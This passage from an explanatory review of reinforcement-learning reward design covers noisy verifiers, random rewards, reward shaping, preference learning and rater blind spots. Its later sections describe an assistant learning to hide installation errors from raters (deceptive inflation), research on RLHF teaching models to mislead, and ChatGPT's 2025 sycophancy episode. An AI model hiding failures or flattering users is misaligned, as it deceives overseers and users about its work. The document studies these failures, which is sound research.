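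The prediction also fails if training uses a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the starting model. Training then settles where this pull balances the pull of the reward. Errors weaken the reward's pull, so they lower the final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

Gupta and Joshi summarise other experiments, whose results are mixed. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.9 per cent without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent of questions reversed, when J was 0.4. In another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered the models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points. A positive J points the average update in the right direction, but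 the noise may still make training fail for a particular model.

Many practical verifiers have a J well above zero. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker on MATH-500 accepted no incorrect answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.9. A language model used as the verifier had a J of about 0.5.

These values can change during training. The false-positive rate of one verifier that works without an answer key rose from 32 to 83 per cent as the model writing the answers got stronger. To keep J positive, the verifier would then have to accept more than 83 per cent of correct answers. The derivation also assumes that errors are random, so it does not cover errors that a policy can learn to exploit, which can do great damage even when they are rare at first.

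### When random rewards seem to work

If the reward is a coin toss, TPR and FPR are equal, so J is zero and the model should not improve. But when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B such a reward in *Spurious Rewards*, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched ones known to be wrong raised it by 24.1 points.

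The same rewards generally did little for Llama models or for OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues therefore looked at what the Qwen model already did before training, and found that it often wrote Python code while working through a problem, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time when they included code and 28.0 per cent when they did not. After training on random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent.

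The switch to code can explain only about half of the observed gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9 per cent.

The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes Qwen's increased use of code to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) can change in one update. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the cap would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards push tokens up as often as down, and without clipping these pushes would cancel out on average. Clipping removes part of the upward push on rare tokens but not on common ones, so the model does more of what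 it already tended to do, which for Qwen included writing code.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate a limit on the effect of clipping and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. In their experiments, clipping made models more confident and less varied, but that alone did not improve accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, so the gains are not confined to Qwen's mathematics models.

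*Reasoning or Memorization?* offers a different explanation, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model could reconstruct the rest of 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might therefore have helped the Qwen model recall answers. On the newly generated arithmetic problems, its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was erratic with random ones and collapsed with reversed ones, much as the theory predicts for a J of 1, 0 and −1.

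Shao and colleagues' own results fit this explanation fairly well. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But memorised answers would not obviously explain the gains Chen and colleagues found in other models.

Some of the reported improvement may not be real. *Incorrect baseline evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the reported scores before training were well below the official ones. Several trained models scored lower than their starting models did when properly tested. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to the wording of its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt can raise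 its initial score. A model can gain many points just by learning to answer in the expected way.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) later removed the maths problems and trained an early version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem. The two setups led to sharply different accuracy, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction seems to bring out behaviour that the model already has, which random updates can then strengthen. The paper suggests using random rewards to look for dormant abilities.

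None of this overturns the condition that J must be above zero. When J is zero, the reward does not push the model towards correct answers on average. Other parts of the training can still change the model, and some models have useful habits that almost any change might strengthen. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains an open question. Someone who claims that a new reward works should also train the same model on random rewards, as *Spurious Rewards* recommends, and count only the gain beyond what random rewards produce.

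### Penalties need a success to compete with

A penalty can make rewards differ between attempts even when every attempt fails. Li and Shi trained agents on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as checking a condition before acting and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. When rewarded only for completing the task, the agents learned to complete it but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. Li and Shi then added a penalty for each violation, a credit for following the rule and a few scripted demonstrations. Violations fell almost to zero, and task success stayed high.

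The same penalty can be harmful if the agent never succeeds. Suppose completing the task adds 1 to the reward and each rule violation subtracts 0.1, so the best policy is to complete the task without breaking any rules. Early in training, all four attempts in a group fail. Three of them break one, two and three rules respectively, and in the fourth the agent does nothing. The rewards are −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and 0, with an average of −0.15. Doing nothing has the reward furthest above the average, so the update reinforces it the most. The agent then tries less often, which makes a first success less likely.

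An agent trained only on penalties can learn to do nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. With no reward for completing the task, doing nothing is the best possible policy, so further training does not lead the agent to attempt the task again. When Li and Shi trained agents on penalties alone, task success fell to zero in every run, while agents trained without penalties continued to make progress. Li and Shi report only this pattern and not its exact size, because results varied a lot between runs with larger models.

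## Intermediate rewards that speed learning without changing the goal

When a learner almost never succeeds, a designer can add smaller rewards for partial progress. In the five-cell corridor, a robot going from cell 1 to the dock in cell 5 must pass through cell 3, so the designer might add a bonus of 0.5 every time it enters cell 3. A robot that moves at random will usually reach cell 3 well before the dock, so it gets feedback much sooner.

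But the bonus also changes the best policy to one that never reaches the dock. A robot that collects the bonus once and carries on to the dock receives rewards of 0, 0.5, 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, its return is 0.45 + 0.729, or about 1.18. A robot that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 forever collects the bonus on every second move, for a return of 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. According to Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

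A small enough bonus would be harmless, but the designer would have to know the environment well enough to calculate a safe size, and would have to recalculate it whenever something changed. In the corridor, with a discount of 0.9, the loop is worth more than the dock only if the bonus is above 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so a bonus of 0.1 is safe. With a discount of 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.02. If the discount stays at 0.9 but the dock is nine cells beyond cell 3, even a bonus of 0.1 makes the loop worth more.

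### Paying for changes in potential

A safer method takes the bonus back when the robot leaves. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding this term leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. This technique is called potential-based shaping.

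Suppose cell 3 has a potential of 0.5 and every other cell has a potential of 0:

| Move | Plain bonus | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| Cell 3 to cell 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Cell 3 to cell 4 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

A robot that goes from cell 2 to cell 3 and back gains 0.45, then loses 0.5 one step later. After discounting, the total is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. Shuttling forever therefore returns 0, and the direct route returns 0.729, as it did before the designer added the intermediate rewards.

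The proof for the general case uses the same cancellation. Over an attempt of T moves, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only the two ends survive:

total shaping = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(first state). Klassen points out that this preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. It also preserves the ranking of every pair of policies from a given starting state, the strict standard that Skalse and Abate defend.

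Some moves in a loop can still earn a positive reward, like the 0.45 above. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people sometimes misstate the theorem on this point. The theorem rules out raising the total return by repeating the loop.

Tasks that end need an extra condition, usually that every final state, including failures, has a potential of zero. Suppose falling down a stairwell next to the dock also ends the attempt. The designer gives the dock a potential of 0 but gives the stairwell a potential of 2 because it is close to the dock. Falling down the stairs on the fourth move then adds 0.9⁴ × 2, or about 1.31, to the return, while docking on the fourth move adds only 0.729. The robot keeps the credit for getting close because it never makes another move that would cancel it.

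The same condition explains why adding a constant to every reward matters in some tasks and not in others. Adding −1 to every step of an endless task lowers all returns equally, so it doesn't change which behavior is best. In a task that ends, it penalizes slow attempts more than fast ones, so it would give the maze robot in Sutton and Barto's exercise an incentive to finish quickly.

### The sense in which other bonuses are unsafe

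Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any term other than a difference of potentials may make a suboptimal policy look best, "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment works can therefore safely add only potential differences. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular environments. For example, the bonus of 0.1 for entering cell 3 is not a difference of potentials, and it is harmless in the original corridor but not in some other environments, such as the longer corridor.

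The converse covers terms that depend only on the latest move. A bonus that depends on the whole attempt can also leave the goal unchanged if the designer subtracts it before the attempt ends. Bahrpeyma describes generalized reward matching, which gives the agent a bonus for exploring and later subtracts all of it, adjusted for discounting. The subtraction at each step may depend on past bonuses but not on future ones. In small grid worlds with rare rewards, agents with uncorrected exploration bonuses settled on suboptimal policies.

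### What the theorem leaves open about speed

A potential that never changes the best policy may still fail to help the learner find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that giving a Q-learner the shaping term is equivalent to raising its initial estimates of the return from each action by Φ(s) in each state s. Given the same experience, a learner with the shaping term and one with the raised estimates make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between a state's estimates, as they do in most common methods.

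A potential is therefore an initial estimate of how good each state is. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor, these values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the first four cells, and 0 for the dock. Every move to the right then earns exactly 0, including the last one, and every other move brings an immediate penalty of between 0.07 and 0.19. A robot that considered only its next reward would go straight to the dock.

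A designer who knew these values would already know the best route, so in practice designers use a rough estimate. Klassen describes a grid world used by Ng and colleagues, where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move succeeded 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the value of each position by dividing its distance to the goal by 0.8, to allow for failed moves, and making the result negative, to match the reward for each step.

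Bad estimates can slow learning. If the designer mistakenly gives cell 1 the highest potential, the robot's initial estimates favor the left end, and it must unlearn them. It will still find the dock with enough experience, but the theorem covers only the best policy, so a robot whose training stops early may still stay near the left wall. Wiewiora warns that initial estimates below the true values can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

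Potential-based shaping does not help some learners. It subtracts the same number from the return of every completed attempt that starts in the same state. The simplest policy gradient method uses only the difference between each return and the average, so the number cancels and the learner makes the same updates as it would without shaping. Q-learning can benefit because it updates its estimates after every move.

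A few results show that intermediate rewards can speed learning. Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong, cited by Bahrpeyma, explain the benefit by the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If that number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region, not of the whole environment. Müller and Kudenko found that with neural networks, adding a constant to all the potentials measurably changed how well shaping worked, even though it changes every return by the same amount and so should not matter.

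### When the designer rewards value by mistake

The ideal potential is the value of a state, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that rewarding the agent with that value each time it visits the state can go badly wrong. The paper distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. A reward should cover only terminal goals, but value covers both.

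The example has three states. Suppose a charity uses an agent to find large donors. On most days the agent waits, for a reward of 0. If it looks for a donor, it has a 1 per cent chance of finding one each day. Hosting the donor gives a reward of −1 a day. Asking for a donation gives a reward of 100, and the agent returns to waiting the next day. The agent maximises its average daily reward over the long run. The donors are an illustration; the original example has rewards of 0, −1 and M, and a small probability ε of leaving the first state.

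| State | True reward | Value compared with waiting | Share of days under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 98.04% |
| Hosting a donor | −1 | 97.06 | 0.98% |
| Receiving a donation | 100 | 99.03 | 0.98% |

The best policy always looks for a donor and then asks for the money. It averages 99/102, or about 0.97 a day. The worst policy finds a donor and hosts them forever without asking, for an average of −1.

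Now suppose the designer encourages hosting by giving it a reward of 1 instead of −1, which is still only a hundredth of the reward for a donation. Under this proxy reward, the policy that asks for donations averages (1 + 100)/102, or about 0.99 a day. Endless hosting averages 1 a day, so it becomes the optimal policy even though it was the worst under the original reward.

Marklund and colleagues generalize this example to a proxy that is a weighted average of the true reward and the value. They prove that however little weight the value has, the worst policy becomes optimal if M is large enough and ε small enough. With the charity's numbers, a 2.1 per cent weight on the value is enough.

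This happens because the environment makes a state with a high reward hard to revisit and a state with a high value but a below-average reward easy to stay in. Each donation is followed by about 100 days of waiting. Hosting brings a small payment every day, which outweighs a large payment that arrives a few times a year.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by rewarding the change in value. A second day with the same donor doesn't change the value, so it earns no extra reward. Marklund and colleagues cite a related 2024 conclusion by Brad Knox and colleagues that training on the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, preserves the optimal policies. When the designer adds a potential equal to the value, the reward becomes this advantage on average. Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly in several environments when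 the reward only approximated the advantage.

### How value gets into rewards learned from choices

The mistake can happen even if nobody adds a bonus to encourage the agent. A standard way to learn a reward is to fit it to people's choices between pairs of short clips. This method assumes that people judge each clip by adding up the rewards within it. But people also care about the situation at the end of the clip. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream for their health.

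Marklund and colleagues model a person who judges each clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state. They consider pairs of single-move clips that start in the same state. The reward for that state cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two final states. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the reward fitted to these choices equals the value function plus a constant. In the charity example, this fitted reward makes endless hosting optimal whenever a donation is worth more than about 1.01. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

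The strongest evidence outside the theory comes from Ibarz and colleagues, who trained an agent on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from people. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. This closely matches the two features, because the agent could reach the final goal only once but could stand on the ladder for any length of time.

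It is only one game, though, and the theorem about small amounts of value covers only the three-state example. Real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues describe a more serious hypothetical case, a therapist program. Therapists treat obsessive hand-washing by asking patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. A program that earns reward for each short success could keep asking patients to resist for just one minute, because a cured patient would stop coming.

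### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Most designers choose rewards by trial and error rather than using potentials or theorems. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session. Each was paid $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

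The task was a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world, where an animal must drink before it can eat. The first 12 participants struggled with the original 36-square grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 16-square grid. The true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the animal was not hungry. Participants chose a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

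Fifty-three per cent of the designers submitted a reward that failed to express the task, meaning that in at least one layout the policy that maximised it fell short of the highest possible true score. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent worked when they were in opposite corners, so a designer who tested only the easier layouts would not have noticed the problem.

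The interviews suggest this happened because most participants were, in effect, writing down something closer to value than to reward. Eighty-three per cent ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave them numbers in that order. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for only thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at most steps, even though the numbers seem a reasonable description of how good each condition is. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

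Ninety-seven per cent of them added rewards that they did not need, since every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

Trial and error can also produce a reward that suits only one learner. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by true score, then changed the discount and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings for discounts of 0.99 and 0.8 was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order. For two different learning rates it was 0.11. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since each reward had only ten runs per setting, but the largest differences persisted over 1,000 further runs.

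In the corridor, for example, a bonus of 0.1 is safe with a discount factor of 0.9 but disastrous with one of 0.99. A potential-based term avoids this failure because its formula includes the discount factor.

In the sessions, 22 participants tried several rewards and each submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Of these participants, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. The comparison does not take into account the settings participants had chosen, so the discarded reward was not necessarily better for their own agent. The finding matters to anyone who reuses a published reward to compare algorithms, because the reward may favour the algorithm its designer was using. All these results come from one toy world with a known true score.

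### Step-level rewards learned from outcomes

A process reward scores the individual steps of an attempt, while an outcome reward scores only the final result. Two projects from 2026 automatically turn outcomes into process rewards for robots that originally received feedback only on whether they completed the task, but the projects offer quite different guarantees.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, compare past successes with past failures. For each situation and action at a given step, they estimate how often it occurred in successful attempts and how often in failed ones:

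process reward = outcome reward + λ × ln(frequency in successes / frequency in failures)

The weight λ scales the added term, and the cap β limits the size of the logarithm. An action that occurred in 40 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures gets a bonus of λ × ln 4, or about 1.39λ, unless the cap reduces it. The method requires some successes, so it usually starts with a robot that can already do the task occasionally.

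Tsao and colleagues prove that, for any past attempts and any positive λ and β, a policy that maximises this process reward also maximises the chance of success. The proof assumes that actions have predictable effects, that the situations and actions can be listed, and that the frequencies are simple counts. When effects are predictable, an action that has led to success once leaves success possible when it is taken again.

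This reasoning fails when an unreliable action succeeds by luck. Suppose a robot can place a part in a bin, which works 90 per cent of the time, or throw it, which works 1 per cent of the time. Its records contain nine successful placements, one failed placement and one lucky throw. Throwing has no recorded failures, so it gets the largest possible bonus. Placing occurred in 90 per cent of successes and in the only failure, so it gets a slight penalty of ln 0.9, or about −0.11. With λ and β both set to 1, throwing has an expected reward of 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 and placing has 0.9 − 0.11 = 0.79. More throws would soon correct the records, but until then the process reward favours the wrong action.

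None of the three assumptions holds exactly for real robots. Tsao and colleagues replace the counts with a neural network that learns to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Their method still took about half as much training to improve π₀, a large model that controls robots from images and written instructions. On some tasks the robots learned with the process reward but not with the outcome reward alone.

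In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate, at every step of an attempt, the probability that the attempt will succeed. At the last step, the model learns to predict the known result, 1 for success or 0 for failure. At each earlier step, it learns to predict its own estimate from one step later, so information about the result spreads backwards through the attempt. They prove that, with unlimited data and ideal fitting, this procedure recovers the true probability of success under the policy that produced the attempts.

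This guarantee covers the estimates, not the policy that maximises them. A probability of success is a value, so using it directly as a reward repeats the charity's mistake. A robot that holds a part just above the bin, with a 0.9 chance of success, would collect 0.9 for every step it waited. Wu and colleagues subtract 1 from the probability because the raw probability favours long attempts. Waiting then earns −0.1 a step, so the robot gets a higher total reward by finishing.

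Subtracting 1 does not make the reward safe in every task, because adding a constant to each step's reward can change which behavior is best when attempts can end early. If dropping the part ended the attempt, thirty careful steps with a 0.8 chance of success would give a total reward of −6, while dropping the part immediately would give about −1. The robot has no such incentive to drop the part if attempts continue after a failure until a time limit, since it keeps receiving −1 at every step.

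The theorem of Ng and colleagues suggests rewarding the change in the estimated probability of success instead. If the estimates rise from 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 1, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.4. Without discounting, the rewards always add up to the final result minus the first estimate, so maximising their sum also maximises the chance of success, even if the estimates along the way are wrong. According to Bahrpeyma's review, when the model changes during training, the potential (here, the estimate) subtracted on leaving a state must equal the one added on arriving there to keep this guarantee.

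Wu and colleagues report that the version that subtracts 1 raised success rates by 5.4 to 13.8 per cent over the initial policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. With physical robots, they kept updating the reward model as the policy improved, and overall success rates rose by 20 to 26 per cent. In unfamiliar conditions, updating the reward model gave success rates 15 to 20 per cent higher than leaving it fixed.

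## Rewards learned from human or AI judgements

Wu and colleagues train their reward model on robot attempts that are known to have succeeded or failed. A simulated backflip or an explanation of a poem has no such result. But people can still tell which of two backflips looks better, and designers can train a reward model on those choices.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The standard recipe comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. People picked the better clip or called it a tie, and the researchers discarded any pair that people found impossible to compare. A neural network then learned to assign a reward to every moment, so that the totals would predict the choices:

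P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It works much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

If the network gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual choice. If someone chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap between the totals a little. If someone chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap by more. With many raters, these changes cancel out when the prediction matches the share who choose A. If 90 out of 100 choose A, the gap settles at ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

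If all 100 raters choose A over B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so no finite gap is best. Designers usually add a penalty for extreme scores to prevent this. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which caps every predicted probability at 95 per cent and stops one careless click from having a huge effect.

The method needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. For the tasks with an existing reward, people spent between 30 minutes and five hours giving this feedback. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers could not see how to write a reward by hand. With language models, A and B are usually two responses to the same prompt.

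### What the comparisons pin down

Adding 5 to both clips' totals leaves the prediction unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't determine the overall level of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues set its average to zero. The level doesn't matter for a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, but it does matter in tasks that can end early, such as the maze robot's.

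Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data:

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with Bradley–Terry errors | Only changes to moves that can never happen |
| Comparisons of whole attempts, with Bradley–Terry errors | Changes to moves that no attempt can reach, and potential-based shaping that gives every starting state the same potential |
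| Comparisons of whole attempts, without errors | All of these, multiplying every reward by a positive number, and possibly others |
| The full set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

(The clips in the top row include an empty one. Comparing a move with nothing at all shows whether its reward is positive, which fixes the overall level, but nobody asks raters to do this.)

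If the designer only wants the best policy for the same environment, the ambiguity in the top two rows is harmless. Surprisingly, error-free comparisons can leave ambiguity that changes which policy is best. Suppose a rater always ranks attempt C above B and B above A. Returns of 0, 1 and 10 for A, B and C fit these rankings, but so do returns of 0, 1 and 1.1. If an agent can either have B for certain or toss a fair coin between A and C, it should toss the coin under the first set of returns, for an average of 5. Under the second set, it should take B, because the coin toss averages only 0.55.

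A rater whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model gives more information, because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap between the returns. If B's return is 1 and C's is 10, the rater would mistakenly choose B about once in 8,100 comparisons. If C's return is only 1.1, the rater would choose B 48 per cent of the time. The gap can be inferred this way only if real raters' mistakes follow the model.

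A reward that is good enough in one environment can also fail in another. Suppose a button sends a robot to the laboratory or the storeroom with equal probability, and the designer infers from an expert's behaviour that pressing it is worth 5 on average. The laboratory and storeroom could be worth 5 each, or 105 and −95 respectively. In a second building, where the button always leads to the laboratory, pressing it would be worth 5 in the first case and 105 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that data that depend only on each action's expected reward place no limit on the learned reward for any action whose effects change in the new environment. Comparing a clip that ends in the laboratory with one that ends in the storeroom would distinguish the equal rewards from the unequal ones.

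### Separating goals from mistakes

Inferring a reward from behaviour, as in the button example, is called inverse reinforcement learning. Even with complete data, the same behaviour can fit different rewards, depending on how competent the person is assumed to be. For example, a chess player who leaves a queen undefended and loses may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose.

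*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward R and a planner p that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Every possible reward fits this behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and acts as the person does. Watching the person for longer therefore never rules out any reward.

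Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour favours absurd ones. The person might want nothing and just happen to act this way, or might want each act for its own sake. A short program can construct either explanation from the behaviour alone, whereas a sensible explanation also has to separate the person's aims from their biases. Even once a sensible explanation is found, one in which the person wants the opposite of what everyone supposes and is systematically bad at getting it is barely longer. The argument is not a complete proof, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, but no one has a language that picks out the sensible explanation for principled reasons.

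Choosing between clips is also behaviour, so inferring a reward from raters' choices requires an assumption about how they choose. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters tend to choose what they value more and err at random. Comparison data can't confirm this, because raters with the opposite reward who tried to pick the worse clip would produce the same data. The assumption is obviously fine for backflips. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that a designer could build in. But the Bradley–Terry assumption fails when raters' errors are systematic. If raters favour a confident tone even in wrong answers, the fitted reward will be higher for confident answers, as if raters wanted confidence. People may also choose a clip because of where it leads, which mixes value into the reward, as in the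 charity example.

### What raters cannot see

Human raters guess at what they cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages.

Suppose a working installation is worth 8, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to fix it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. Half of all installations fail, and successful ones always print a message. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the installation failed unseen and a 90 per cent chance that the assistant skipped it, so the rater values an empty log at −0.6.

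| Behaviour | True average | Average judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this rater's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. Hiding them would stop being rewarded only if the rater believed that more than five in six empty logs concealed a failure. In Lang and colleagues' version, simulated agents switched behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

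Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a learned policy looks better than the truly best policy because it makes raters overestimate it more. Raters who are too suspicious cause a different failure, overjustification. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater assumes that silence means laziness, the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

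A designer who knows what raters believe when they see each log can correct for those beliefs when fitting the reward. In four small tests with a simulated rater, the usual method never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three, once by luck. In the fourth, successful installations looked the same to the rater whether or not the assistant hid errors, so the comparisons could not determine the value of each outcome separately. The correction also requires a model of each rater's beliefs, which nobody has for a real workforce.

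The well-known evidence from real raters is weaker than it first seemed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge answers about long passages and ten minutes to judge programs. They reported that RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They do not doubt that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and the installation example shows why. How often models learn to mislead in ordinary training remains an open question.

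### Raters who like to be agreed with

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the model began flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI started to reverse the update three days later. The update, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

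Sycophancy means affirming what a user believes or feels when the facts warrant a different response. The usual explanation is that raters like agreement and reward models learn this preference. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset released by Anthropic. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But no single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also increased that chance.

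Agreeing with the user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators across five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether raters favour flattery therefore depends heavily on who they are and what they are asked to do.

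Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a preference gets into the reward. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and pair each response that agrees with each one that corrects it. If P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response in a pair, a Bradley–Terry reward that fits the raters exactly will favour agreement on average when

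average of ln(P / (1 − P)) > 0

A behaviour can win most comparisons and still receive a lower reward than the alternative. Suppose agreement beats correction 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing response is dangerous. Agreement wins 54 per cent of all comparisons. But the logarithm of its odds of winning is +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. The average is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

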